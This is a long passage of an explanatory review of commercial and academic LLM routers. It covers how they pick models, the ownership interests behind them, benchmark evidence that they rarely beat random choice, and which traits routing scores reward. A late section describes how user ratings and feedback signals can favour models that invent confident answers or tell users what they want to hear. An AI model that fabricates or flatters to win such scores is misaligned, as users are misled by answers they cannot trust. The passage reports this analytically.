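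OpenRouter lists task difficulty, benchmark results, live prices and prompt caching as the criteria for its *Auto Router* on the product page. It no longer lists popularity, so the description by Wang and colleagues, who used the router on 25 and 26 August, applies to an earlier version.

Under popularity routing, a new model needed paying users before the router would choose it. OpenRouter now says it evaluates new models as they come out, so one with good benchmark results could receive queries before it has many users. The choice of benchmarks is therefore important, but OpenRouter's guide does not list them or give weights for quality, price or caching.

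Prompt caching often makes it cheaper to stay with the model already handling a conversation. A provider can store its processed form of the earlier messages and charge less when the model rereads them, whereas a new model has to process them all from the start. For example, if the current model charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, rereading a 40,000-token conversation costs $0.008. A rival that charges $1 per million ordinary input tokens would cost $0.04, five times as much, even if its ordinary price is half that of the current model. OpenRouter says that its router therefore tends to change the reasoning effort instead, and switches models only when the gain is worth the cost. A change of task, a repeated error or a failing test can justify a switch.

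Users can choose a low, medium or high cost setting. They can also request a record of the models considered for a query, their estimated costs and the reason for the choice. According to the guide, the router considers some older models only if a user asks for them, so the default roster must be smaller than the full catalogue. Wang and colleagues could not determine the size of the default roster in August, so they recorded the whole catalogue of 415 models instead.

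### Azure, Not Diamond, vLLM and OrcaRouter

Wang and colleagues also describe the other routers they tested. The table gives each router's stated method and the models it could choose from in their test.

| Router | How it chooses | Roster | What the customer can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Model Router (Microsoft) | Estimates which model will give the best result for the query | 21 models | Priority, including "balanced" and "quality" |
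| Not Diamond | Weighs cost against estimated performance | 132 models | Priority for cost or quality |
| vLLM Semantic Router | Sorts the query into a category and picks the model with the highest measured accuracy there | 26 models, chosen by the researchers | Categories, test data and models |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive mode | Learns from traffic, weighing quality, cost, delay and reliability | 187 models | Adaptive mode |
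| Nadir | Uses cost and estimated performance to pick a tier | 2 or 3 models, chosen by the researchers | The model in each tier |

Microsoft's statement doesn't define "best result". It could mean the answer most likely to be correct, the one a judge model would prefer or the one users would rate highest. These criteria can lead to different choices, as the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed. Not Diamond's "estimated performance" is ambiguous in the same way.

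The vLLM router is easier to interpret. A small text classifier assigns each query to a category the operator has defined, such as mathematics or coding, and the router sends it to the model that scored highest on the operator's test questions for that category. Price doesn't affect the choice, so a model that scores slightly higher gets every query in the category even if it costs ten times as much. The operator effectively decides what quality means by defining the categories and choosing the test questions.

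OrcaRouter is a bandit router, like BaRP, and uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm. Wang and colleagues sent it 1,000 queries before their test so that it could settle. Its developers say it converges on the best option from real traffic, which requires some signal of whether an answer was good. Unlike delay and cost, quality is not easy to record automatically. The developers do not identify the quality signal in their stated criteria, although it could affect which models gain traffic as much as the algorithm does.

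A router may send queries to only a few of the models it offers. Across 800 test queries, Not Diamond used 5 of its 132 models at each setting. Azure used 13 of its 21 on "balanced" and 10 on "quality". OrcaRouter spread the queries over 96 models. Some were so old that their developers had withdrawn them, and Wang and colleagues could no longer get answers from them.

Some products leave most of the choice to the customer. With LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]*, the customer assigns models to tiers, and the router matches each query to a tier. Nadir works similarly, but when Wang and colleagues used it, customers could choose from only four Claude models. Merge Gateway, which they left out of the test, focuses on live cost, speed and delay and does not predict which model will succeed on a given query.

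### Automatic selection in coding tools

A coding assistant may call a model dozens of times during one job to read files, write code and run tests. Wang and colleagues excluded the routers in Cursor, Factory and Entelligence because these can choose a model again at each turn. Such routers can use information from earlier turns, which a router that receives only a single query doesn't have. OpenRouter's Auto Code, which is for coding agents, runs on the same engine as its Auto Router, with a policy tuned for coding.

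Vendors advertise these tools mainly by how much money they save. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, lists Factory's claim of 20–25% and Not Diamond's claim of about 30% for coding models. It also lists Augment Code's router, Prism. A percentage saving depends on which model the customer would otherwise have used, and it doesn't show how the router judges code.

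The default setting also affects how much a router decides. Replit, which sells a tool for building software, advises users in its *Use Auto Mode* guide to let Auto Mode pick a model for each task and to choose manually only when they need that control. Users who follow this advice leave nearly all choices to Replit's router.

### Filters that exclude models

A router removes the models a customer does not allow before it compares the rest. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that companies can set priorities for cost, speed and performance, and specify which models or providers they trust with their data. Strength elsewhere can offset a model's low score on price or speed, but not its exclusion by the customer.

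OpenRouter applies several filters:

- Capability filters remove models that cannot handle the request, such as an image sent to a text-only model.
- Data rules can require zero data retention, which means that the provider keeps no copy of the query or the answer.
- Customers can restrict the router to certain providers, or to providers with which they already have accounts.
- Lists of allowed and excluded models can admit or block a single model or everything from one developer.

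If nothing passes the filters, the request fails. An administrator can also stop employees from overriding the company's lists.

Filters limit a model's deployment share no matter how well it performs. If customers who account for 30% of a router's queries block a model, it can receive at most 70% of the queries. Similarly, a model whose providers all retain data receives none of the traffic that requires zero retention, even if it is as good as a model that does. Its developer could remove this disadvantage without improving the model, by finding a provider that doesn't retain data.

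### Choosing among providers of one model

After a router picks a model, a marketplace may still have to choose which company will run it. OpenRouter bases this choice on the customer's preferences, live price, latency, the provider's recent uptime and the state of the prompt cache. The price-weighted rule described earlier is the basic version. Customers can also set a maximum price, which excludes providers that charge more.

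Price matters less when a model has to use tools, such as programs that search the web or run code. In March 2026 OpenRouter introduced Auto Exacto, which is on by default for requests that include tools. Every five minutes it reassesses each provider on its text generation speed, its record on tool calls and the model's benchmark scores when that provider runs it. A provider that runs a degraded copy of a model could lose these requests even if it is the cheapest.

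Competition between providers can also affect which model the Auto Router picks, now that it uses live prices. If several companies host an open model and undercut one another, that model becomes a cheaper option. A closed model with one seller becomes cheaper only if its developer cuts the price.

### Who owns the router and what it earns

An operator could profit from sending queries to one model rather than another. OpenRouter adds no charge for using the Auto Router, but it takes a percentage of what customers spend, so it earns more on a query when a more expensive model answers. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an estimate by a private research firm, puts the fee at about 5%. At that rate, OpenRouter would earn $200 from a million queries at $0.004 each and $1,000 from a million at $0.020 each.

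OpenRouter also has reasons to recommend cheap models. Customers use routers largely to save money, and they could leave if their bills rose. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper tokens, while total revenue kept growing. When OpenRouter introduced popularity routing, it made the cheapest band the default, which reduced its fee on each query. The current default costs more per task than its predecessor, and OpenRouter says this lets the router pick from a wider range of models. The higher cost also brings in more fees, but that alone does not show why the company made the change.

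The payments company Stripe announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. It completed the purchase on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Stripe did not disclose a price when it confirmed the deal, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier.

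The sale could weaken the incentive to favour expensive models. Semafor argues in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) that Stripe can accept a low margin on routing because it can earn money from related services such as billing, tax and fraud prevention. But the deal creates a new conflict of interest. Stripe already processes payments for companies that sell models, as Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) points out, and now owns a service that helps buyers choose among those companies. A large model developer could be a valuable payments customer while also competing for the router's traffic.

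Both companies say they will stay neutral. OpenRouter (2026) promised users "every model on equal footing" and routing that serves their interests. Its chief executive, Alex Atallah, described both companies as neutral infrastructure. Customers could hold the company to these public commitments, but the commitments are not independent checks of how the router behaves.

Owners and investors that develop models have a more direct interest. Before the sale, OpenRouter's backers included CapitalG, a venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *Stripe Clinches Over $7 Billion Deal to Buy AI Firm OpenRouter*. Google's Gemini models compete for traffic on OpenRouter. Microsoft operates the Azure router and sells access to models through its cloud. When Wang and colleagues looked at Amazon's Bedrock router, it could choose among Amazon's own Nova models and older models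 from Anthropic and Meta. Amazon presumably keeps more of the revenue when Nova answers, because it doesn't have to share that revenue with another developer.

Ramp launched its own service, Router.com, on the day Stripe announced its purchase. Ramp mainly sells software for managing company spending, so it has a commercial reason to reduce its customers' AI bills. Wang and colleagues left Router.com out of their test because it does not choose a model for each query.

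These interests are not evidence that any operator has favoured a model. To test for favouritism, an outsider could check whether a router picks its owner's model more often than rival models with the same price, speed and benchmark results, comparing only models that passed the customer's filters. OpenRouter's decision records list the candidates and their estimated costs, but without knowing which benchmarks the router uses and how it weights them, an outsider could not tell a biased choice from one based on predicted quality.

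## Do routers send work to the models that do it best?

On the evidence so far, routers only roughly match work to the models that do it best. They can usually identify the type of query, but they are poor at predicting which model will answer that particular query correctly. The most direct evidence about commercial products is a test that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026. Several studies of academic routers help explain its results.

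### Six commercial routers against a random choice

Wang and colleagues sent 800 benchmark queries to six routers in 14 settings. They drew 100 queries from each of eight categories: coding, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, factual questions, office work, tool use and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They recorded which model each router picked, then ran that model themselves to measure every router's costs and answers in the same way.

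The researchers compared each router with a baseline that chooses a model without using the query. The baseline sends each query to Anthropic's Opus 5 with a fixed probability, and otherwise to Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which costs 96% less. Raising the probability raises the average cost, so the researchers could make the baseline spend the same amount as each router. A router with equally good models to choose from and any useful information about the queries should do better than the baseline.

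| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 queries | Correct answers | Gap to random choice at that cost (points) | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter Auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 | 7 |
| OpenRouter Auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 | 10 |
| OpenRouter Auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 | 7 |
| OpenRouter Auto beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 | 7 |
| OpenRouter Auto beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 | 6 |
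| OpenRouter Auto beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 | 10 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 | 13 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 | 10 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 | 5 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 | 5 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 | 6 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 | 2 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 | 3 |
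| OrcaRouter, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 | 96 |

No router beat choosing models at random. In 13 of the 14 settings, the router did worse by more than the margin of error. The exception was the vLLM router, which the researchers had set up with their own training questions. At $10 per 1,000 queries, random choice produced correct answers 81.2% of the time, slightly more often than any router, including two that cost over ten times as much.

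The comparison somewhat disadvantages the routers. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash less than two weeks before the test, and some routers did not offer it yet. For those routers, the researchers also ran a random choice between two slightly older OpenAI models, GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol. Against the pair their router offered, five of the 14 settings came within the margin of error and the other nine still did worse. The researchers had also tested 26 models on these kinds of tasks before choosing their pair, which few customers could do. The test therefore shows that routers do worse than a well-chosen pair of models, but a customer who picked two models carelessly might still gain from using a router.

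### Four patterns in the routers' choices

The researchers looked for reasons by checking whether routers sent harder queries to stronger models. They measured a query's difficulty by the fraction of the 26 models that failed it, and a model's ability by its score on a public index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They took every pair of queries that differed in difficulty and had gone to models of different ability. Their measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, is the fraction of those pairs in which the harder query went to the stronger model, minus the fraction in which it went to the weaker one. It is 1 for a router that always gives harder queries to stronger models and about 0 for one that ignores difficulty.

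The highest gamma for any commercial setting was 0.18, for Azure on "quality", which means the harder query went to the stronger model in 59% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues call this difficulty blindness. Because the index scores are approximate for some models, the researchers recalculated gamma 1,000 times with random errors added, and no router's gamma exceeded 0.19.

A second pattern is length reversal, in which a router tends to send queries with longer answers to cheaper models. Harder queries tend to need longer answers (gamma = 0.52), so a router that responded to difficulty would tend to send those queries to expensive models. Five settings showed significant length reversal: three of OpenRouter's, and the "quality" settings of Azure and Not Diamond.

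The routers also tended to send most queries from one benchmark to the same model, which the researchers call semantic matching. They measured it with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 if the router's choice is unrelated to the benchmark a query comes from and 1 if the benchmark fully determines the choice. The vLLM router, which sorts queries by category, scored 0.79. OrcaRouter scored about 0 because it spread each benchmark's queries over dozens of models, and the others scored between 0.36 and 0.68. Some matching is reasonable because some benchmarks are harder than others, but within a single benchmark, the routers' choices had almost no relation to difficulty. Such a router might send every question from a mathematics benchmark, easy or hard, to the same model.

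The last pattern is a poor selection of models. Few of the 26 models offered a combination of price and accuracy that no other model or mixture of models could beat, yet most routers spread queries over many of the others. Across all the routers, 182 queries went to Mistral NeMo, which the researchers ranked as the weakest model that Not Diamond chose. Nadir used only a few models, but none of them was both cheap and good value.

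Wang and colleagues found little support for two possible reasons to use a large roster: that mid-priced models suit queries of middling difficulty, and that models specialise. Even a router that knew every query's difficulty in advance would lose at most one point of accuracy by using the best two models instead of the best roster of any size. To test for specialisation, they predicted each result from one ability score per model and one difficulty score per query. Adding eight dimensions for particular strengths improved the predictions only slightly.

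The researchers also built their own router, which chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. It estimates a query's difficulty from the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, as that model reads the query. The router avoided all four patterns, but its accuracy was no better than choosing randomly between the same two models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5, so choosing well between them could improve accuracy very little. The researchers conclude that the roster of models determined nearly all of the accuracy.

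Their test covers only part of what routers do. All the queries were in English and came from benchmarks, which may not resemble customers' requests. Each was a single message, so the routers had no earlier conversation to use, and even for tool tasks they received no description of the tools. The researchers ran each model only once per query, so some successes and failures were due to luck. All six researchers work at a company, Fastino Labs, and it is unclear whether it sells a competing router, which would give it an interest in the result. However, the paper's own router did no better than chance, which would not help Fastino sell one.

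### Why the usual objective neglects the hardest queries

Part of the difficulty blindness follows from what operators ask routers to do. The Rasch model, a standard formula from the theory of exams, gives the probability that a model with ability θ answers a query of difficulty d correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The gain from using a stronger model with ability θ₁ instead of a weaker one with ability θ₂ is the difference between their probabilities. With abilities of 3 and 1, the gain changes with difficulty as follows.

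| Difficulty | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The gain peaks at a difficulty of 2, midway between the two abilities. This holds for any pair. As a query gets harder, both probabilities fall, and the gain stops growing at the point where they fall equally fast. The Rasch curve is steepest where difficulty equals ability and flattens symmetrically on either side. Two different models can therefore be at equally steep points only if one is as far above the difficulty as the other is below it, which gives

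d = (θ₁ + θ₂) / 2.

If the stronger model's extra cost is worth 0.20 in quality, a router following the cost-quality rule sends the queries at difficulties 2 and 4 to the stronger model. It sends both the very easy query at −1 and the hard one at 5 to the weaker model. The stronger model is more than six times as likely to solve the hard query, but the rule depends only on the absolute gain, which is ten extra correct answers per hundred attempts for both queries.

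Wang and colleagues checked this by pairing Opus 5 with a much weaker model, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the queries into five bands by difficulty and sent one band at a time to Opus. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent the second-hardest band than when they sent the hardest. Sending the second-hardest band also worked better on two of three older datasets.

Answer length makes the neglect worse. Every answer counts equally towards accuracy, but long answers cost more, so a router can raise accuracy at little cost by using the strong model where its answers will be short. Sending Opus the fifth of queries with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy, 1.6 points less than sending it the hardest fifth, at about 1.5% of the price. A router that predicts answer length and gives cost a high weight will tend to send the strong model queries with short answers,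 which would explain the length reversal.

A router that knows exactly how hard each query is can even score worse than random choice on this measure. With gpt-oss-20b and Opus to choose from and a budget of $40 per 1,000 queries, a router that always gave Opus the hardest queries scored 6.4 points below random choice, because those queries were also among the longest and Opus often got them wrong too.

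Whether routers should behave differently depends on what customers want. Wang and colleagues believe that people would want the more capable model to attempt a very hard query even if it will probably fail, though they admit that this is a judgement. A customer who pays only for correct answers could reasonably disagree. Either way, the routers' poor results can't be blamed on the usual objective, because the researchers judged the random choice by the same accuracy and cost, and a router that pursued that objective well would have beaten the random choice.

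### The routing plateau

Academic routers have a similar problem. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same training and test queries for every method. The top five methods' average scores across the benchmarks differed by only 0.22 points.

One of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbours, came second, 0.06 points behind the winner. It finds the past queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. More elaborate designs, including IRT-Router and RouterDC, did worse.

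All of the routers performed far below what the models could have achieved together. Lu and colleagues measured this with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. The best router trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Most of the gap came from queries that only a few models could answer. On RouterBench, these made up 13% of the queries but 64% of the gap. The routers kept sending them to models with strong overall records, when often only a different model could answer.

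No real router could match the oracle, because the oracle benefits from lucky guesses. If nine models each guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 92% chance that at least one is right, but a router couldn't tell which one from the question. Lu and colleagues tested for luck by running the models ten times and counting a model as correct on a question only if most of its attempts were correct. About 93% of the gap remained, so guesses that vary between attempts explain little of it, though the test would still count a model that made the same lucky guess every time.

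More data and training helped only a little. The researchers enlarged one benchmark from about 23,000 training queries to about 302,000, used larger networks to read the queries and trained those networks fully. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points on average. The researchers suspect that the query alone doesn't contain enough information, and suggest also giving routers the beginning of each model's answer.

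Their results may seem to conflict with the weak specialisation that Wang and colleagues found. If models hardly specialise, the strongest model should usually be the right choice for a hard query. The age of the models probably explains some of the difference. Older sets of models had more varied strengths, and on one dataset of older models, Wang and colleagues also found that routing by source beat routing by difficulty. In both studies, though, the routers got little from the individual query beyond its general type.

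### Collapse onto the costliest model, or the cheapest

A router that cannot distinguish between queries may send nearly all of them to one model, which researchers call routing collapse. Two 2026 studies found collapses in opposite directions.

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) studied routers that discard every model above a price limit and then pick the one with the highest predicted quality. As the limit rose on RouterBench, several routers began sending almost every query to GPT-4, the most expensive of the 11 models. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. For 94.7% of the benchmark's queries, at least two models with different prices did equally well.

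Lai and colleagues investigated why the routers overspent by splitting each predicted score into the model's average score over all queries and an adjustment for the query at hand. When an expensive and a cheap model were equally good, three common kinds of router chose the expensive one 93% to 99% of the time using only the averages. Using only the adjustments, they chose it 46% to 49% of the time, about the same as chance. The routers therefore favored GPT-4 because of its high average score, and they did so even on the queries they had been trained on.

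*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) reports that, in a test of three routers, 621 queries went to a model too small for them and only one went to a model larger than necessary. Garg and Sagtani ran four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model and had a judge model mark the answers. They labelled each training query with the smallest model that earned full marks, which was the smallest of the four for 79.3% of the queries, and trained the routers to predict that label. On 3,000 new queries, all three routers chose the smallest model almost every time, so their accuracy matched that of always choosing it.

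Accuracy suffered on harder material. On medical exam questions, the models the router chose answered correctly 39.2% of the time, compared with about 83% for the largest model. One question asked which supplement a breastfed baby needed. The smallest model answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

Garg and Sagtani's own checks suggest that query length hardly affected their router's choices. They describe its behaviour as length-based triage because an analysis ranked length as the most influential input. But the results stayed the same when they removed the length measurements, and also when they replaced all the inputs with random numbers. Length may have moved the router's scores slightly, but seldom by enough to change the model it picked. When they trained a router to give all four labels equal weight, it did use every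 model, but it identified the right one only 31% of the time on average across the four labels, compared with 25% for guessing.

The two collapses have the same cause, and which one happens depends on what the router learns to predict. In this invented example, a cheap model and a strong model both answer the same 100 queries.

| Result | Queries |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 70 |
| Only the strong model right | 15 |
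| Only the cheap model right | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

On 100 queries, the strong model is right 85 times and the cheap one 75 times. If a router that can't tell the queries apart predicts each model's quality, it forecasts 0.85 and 0.75 every time and sends all 100 queries to the strong model. If it instead predicts the cheapest adequate model, it learns from 75 queries labelled with the cheap model and 15 labelled with the strong one, so it sends all 100 to the cheap model. The best division would send 15 queries to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one, and would get 90 right.

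The cost-quality rule would not fix this by itself. If the forecasts never vary, the rule sends every query to the strong model when its extra cost is worth less than 0.10 in quality, and none when it is worth more. Lai and colleagues propose a router that ranks models by quality when they clearly differ in quality and by price when they are about equal. This saves money on ties, but the router still has to identify them. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, it was about as accurate as the other leading methods.

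### Routers that beat single models

Other researchers report much better results. Moslem and Kelleher conclude in their survey that a well-designed router can outperform even the strongest single model by using the strengths of several.

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence for this. The paper introduced a shared software library, published in August, and used it to compare more than a dozen routers choosing among 18 open models of widely varying size and price. On general language tasks, the best router, RouterDC, scored 80.56. That was 14.6% higher than the 70.29 scored by always using the largest model, which was also the most expensive option.

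However, Feng and colleagues compared the routers with only two fixed choices, the smallest model and the largest, and the largest was a weak baseline. It averaged 38.72 across all the text, memory, image, video and time-series tasks, compared with 37.94 for the smallest. Size is an unreliable guide to quality when models come from different developers and years, so one of the other 16 models might have done considerably better than either.

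EloRouter ignores the query and chooses models by their overall rating, which is similar to a chess rating. It averaged 44.68, close to the 45.46 of GraphRouter, the best router overall. But on the general language tasks it scored only 64.15, far behind GraphRouter and RouterDC at about 80.5, so looking at the query probably helped there.

That advantage was not consistent. Only four of the nine routers that make a single choice beat the largest model on general tasks. RouterDC did best on those tasks but scored below the largest model on average across all tasks. It also came 17th of the 20 methods with complete results in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. Routers that split a query into parts and consulted several models did worse on average than either fixed choice.

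Feng and colleagues also tested the routers with real users. Fifteen people on the messaging service Slack compared pairs of answers, and the researchers checked how often each router chose the model the person preferred. A router that takes account of the individual user agreed with 83.05% of the preferences in the test conversations, while EloRouter, which relies on general reputation, agreed with 82.20%. The test covered only eight conversations, so this difference means little, but general reputation was enough to predict most of these preferences.

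Agrawal and Gupta (2025) used a stronger comparison in *LLMRank*. Their router describes each query by features such as task type, difficulty and the knowledge it requires. On RouterBench, the router averaged 0.843 for quality and cost about a third as much as GPT-4, the best single model, which averaged 0.812.

A router could achieve some of these gains by recognising the type of question. One of the larger gains came on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense that supplied 28% of the questions. The router scored 0.914 on it, and GPT-4 scored 0.860. If another model is better than GPT-4 on HellaSwag overall, a router only needs to recognise HellaSwag questions and send them to that model. The models are also old, and a gap that a router could easily exploit in 2023 may have closed since.

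Some of the disagreement arises because beating the best single model is different from beating a random mixture of models. RouteLLM did beat a random mixture, but its two models, Mixtral and GPT-4, were further apart in quality than Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. A router can also improve results more when its models have different strengths. On current evidence, routing can save a lot of money compared with using the strongest model for everything, and it can raise quality when the set of models is varied. Commercial routers have not yet been shown to beat a simple mixture of two good current models.

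### What decides a model's share instead

When a router's forecasts vary little within a type of query, it tends to send all queries of that type to the same model. The choice depends first on the roster of available models, and even a weak model on it can receive queries, as Mistral NeMo did. Wang and colleagues consider a poor roster the likelier explanation when a commercial router does worse than choosing at random.

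General reputation comes next, measured by average benchmark results or, in OpenRouter's popularity routing, by what other customers use. An average doesn't show which queries a model gets right. A third model in the invented example might be priced like the strong one and solve all ten of the queries that the other two got wrong, but only 65 of the remaining 90. Its average would be 0.75, so a router that relies on averages would send it nothing, although a perfect router could use it to raise the number of correct answers from 90 to 100. If those ten queries all concerned tax law, a router that sorts by topic could detect the model's strength and send it that topic. If they were scattered across many topics, neither router would send the model any traffic.

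Routers then weigh a model's reputation against its price, and small errors in measured quality can matter a great deal at this stage. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied operators who test several router configurations and deploy the cheapest one that meets their standard. The routers could decline to answer, so a standard might allow errors on at most 30% of answered queries and require answers to at least 60% of all queries. On fresh queries from RouterBench, 32% of the deployed configurations broke the standard they had passed, more often by declining too many queries than by making too many errors.

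The failures come from picking the cheapest configuration that passes a noisy test. Some configurations pass only because the test queries happened to suit them, and the cheapest one that passes is often one of these, since saving money usually means using weaker models or answering fewer queries. When Hu and colleagues required a safety margin of five points and allowed a slightly higher cost, the failure rate fell to about 7%. Without that margin, an operator can give cheap models more work than their real quality justifies, even after testing them.

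## Which traits besides quality can a routing score reward?

A router can give different scores to two models that do a job equally well. One model may cost less, write shorter answers, sound more certain or refuse less often, and any of these traits can raise its score if the score depends on price, speed, people's votes or another model's ratings. To test whether a score rewards a trait, a researcher can hold task quality fixed, vary the trait and see whether the score changes. Much of the evidence below comes from how people and judge models rate single answers, so it shows what a router could learn from such ratings rather than what routers have done.

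### Low prices, short answers and little deliberation

A cost penalty favours cheap models by design, and it also favours brief ones if it accounts for answer length. Suppose two models charge $10 per million output tokens and both have a predicted quality of 0.90. One needs 400 tokens for a query ($0.004) and the other needs 800 ($0.008). At λ = 2.5 per dollar, the brief model scores 0.890 and the wordy one 0.880, so the brief model gets the query. Many customers would be happy with that. But if the extra 400 tokens contain a useful warning that the quality measure doesn't capture, the warning only lowers the model's score.

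A heavy cost penalty can also cause length reversal, in which queries with longer answers go to cheaper models. Wang and colleagues found that when two queries went to models of different cost on OpenRouter's medium setting, the one that needed the longer answer went to the cheaper model about 62% of the time. Nadir showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction. Commercial operators seldom publish their scoring rules, so the cost penalty is a likely but unproven cause of length reversal in their routers.

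Charging each query the model's average cost, instead of the cost of that particular answer, would remove the incentive to save expensive models for short answers. When Wang and colleagues calculated costs this way, sorting queries by source no longer beat random choice at any budget. But the change would not help a model that is wordy on every query, because its average cost would still be high.

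A latency penalty works against models that reason at length before answering, and the effect depends on how the operator measures time. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* compares time per token, which ignores answer length, with the time a user waits for the whole answer. The researchers ran open models on 201 mathematics problems from telecommunications, with up to 32 requests at once on a single graphics processor.

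| Model | Correct answers | Time per token | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, with reasoning | 72.4% | 40 ms | 564 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, without reasoning | 66.3% | 26 ms | 36 s |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 67.3% | 29 ms | 214 s |

Reasoning made Gemma 6.1 points more accurate but added almost nine minutes to the wait. An operator willing to give up 0.02 points of accuracy for each second saved would turn reasoning off. Qwen with reasoning is only 10% slower per token than Gemma without it, but its users wait six times as long.

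The researchers then limited their router on one measure or the other. With a limit of 25 milliseconds per token, it got 67.4% of the problems right and users waited 194 seconds on average. With a limit of 25 seconds per answer, it got 62.3% right and users waited 28 seconds, slightly over the limit because the test problems took longer than the training ones. This is direct evidence that the technical choice of how to measure a router's speed can determine how much deliberation users get.

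Operators can penalise energy use too. Moslem and Kelleher describe GreenServ, a router that measures the energy each query consumes and learns to balance it against accuracy when choosing among 16 open models. Like a cost penalty, an energy penalty favours models that do less computation per answer.

Length can also matter in a cascade that has no such penalty. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* tests a checker whose inputs are the query, the cheap model's answer and the answer's length. On 90 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the cascade got 83.1% right when the checker chose which answers to replace with the strong model's. Replacing the same number of answers at random gave 77.0%, and replacing the longest answers gave 84.1%, so the checker did no better than a rule based on length alone.

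On AIME that rule is reasonable, because a small model that writes at great length has often gone wrong. But it would unfairly penalize a model whose correct answers are also long. The researchers partly avoid this by training a separate checker for each model, which compares the model's long answers with its own short ones.

### Certainty, style and agreement in people's votes

Preference labels record what people liked, and people can like a reply for reasons other than correctness. The clearest recent evidence concerns definite answers and comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 599 people rated replies to a series of 18 questions. Some replies were correct, some were plausible inventions, and in four of the five groups some were plain statements that the system couldn't answer. The researchers prepared correct and invented replies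 to the same questions, so differences in topic could not explain the ratings.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated invented answers as less accurate than correct ones. A short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

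If a router were trained on satisfaction ratings like those Nahar and colleagues collected, a model that fabricates answers would score higher than one that responds "I don't know." The harm might not show up in later ratings unless users found out that an answer was wrong and changed their rating. The study did not test a router, and its participants rated replies one at a time instead of voting between two.

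Votes may also reward length, tidy formatting and agreement with the voter's opinions. Any effect on routers has to be inferred from the labels, because the studies of RouteLLM and its successors do not separate these traits from quality. The separation is especially hard for RouteLLM, which trains on the query and the winner but not the answers. If strong models tend to write longer and better-formatted replies than weak ones, RouteLLM cannot distinguish a vote for formatting from a vote for a stronger model's ability. It would then overestimate how much the strong model helps, especially on queries where voters care about presentation.

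Such a bias would favour strong models as a group over weak ones, because RouteLLM predicts which of the two groups will win. A router that estimates a separate score for each model could favour one developer's house style over another's. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which Moslem and Kelleher also survey, does this kind of scoring. It uses past votes to predict how strongly people would prefer each model's answer to a given query.

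Personal routers could reward agreement even more. GMTRouter, another system in the survey, learns which model a particular user will prefer from a few of that user's earlier ratings. This could help users, for example by giving concise models to people who like concise answers. But someone who gives high ratings to replies that confirm their views would tend to get the most agreeable model available, while a more sceptical user would get a different one. Even if these biases averaged out across all users, they could still affect each user.

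Routers that learn from live traffic often have to infer satisfaction from behaviour. According to the survey, MixLLM updates its choices from simple positive or negative feedback. Bae and colleagues (2026) treat a repeated query as a sign that the user was unhappy with the answer. That signal would favour a model that gives convincing wrong answers over one that gives correct but unwelcome answers, if users respond to the unwelcome ones by asking again.

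### Judge models and their tastes

A judge model can label answers far faster than a person can, but any bias it has affects every label. A common worry is that judges favour models from their own developer, or models that write as they do. In RouteLLM's extra training data, GPT-4 compared its own answers with Mixtral's, so any favouritism towards its own answers would have raised the predicted value of GPT-4, the expensive model.

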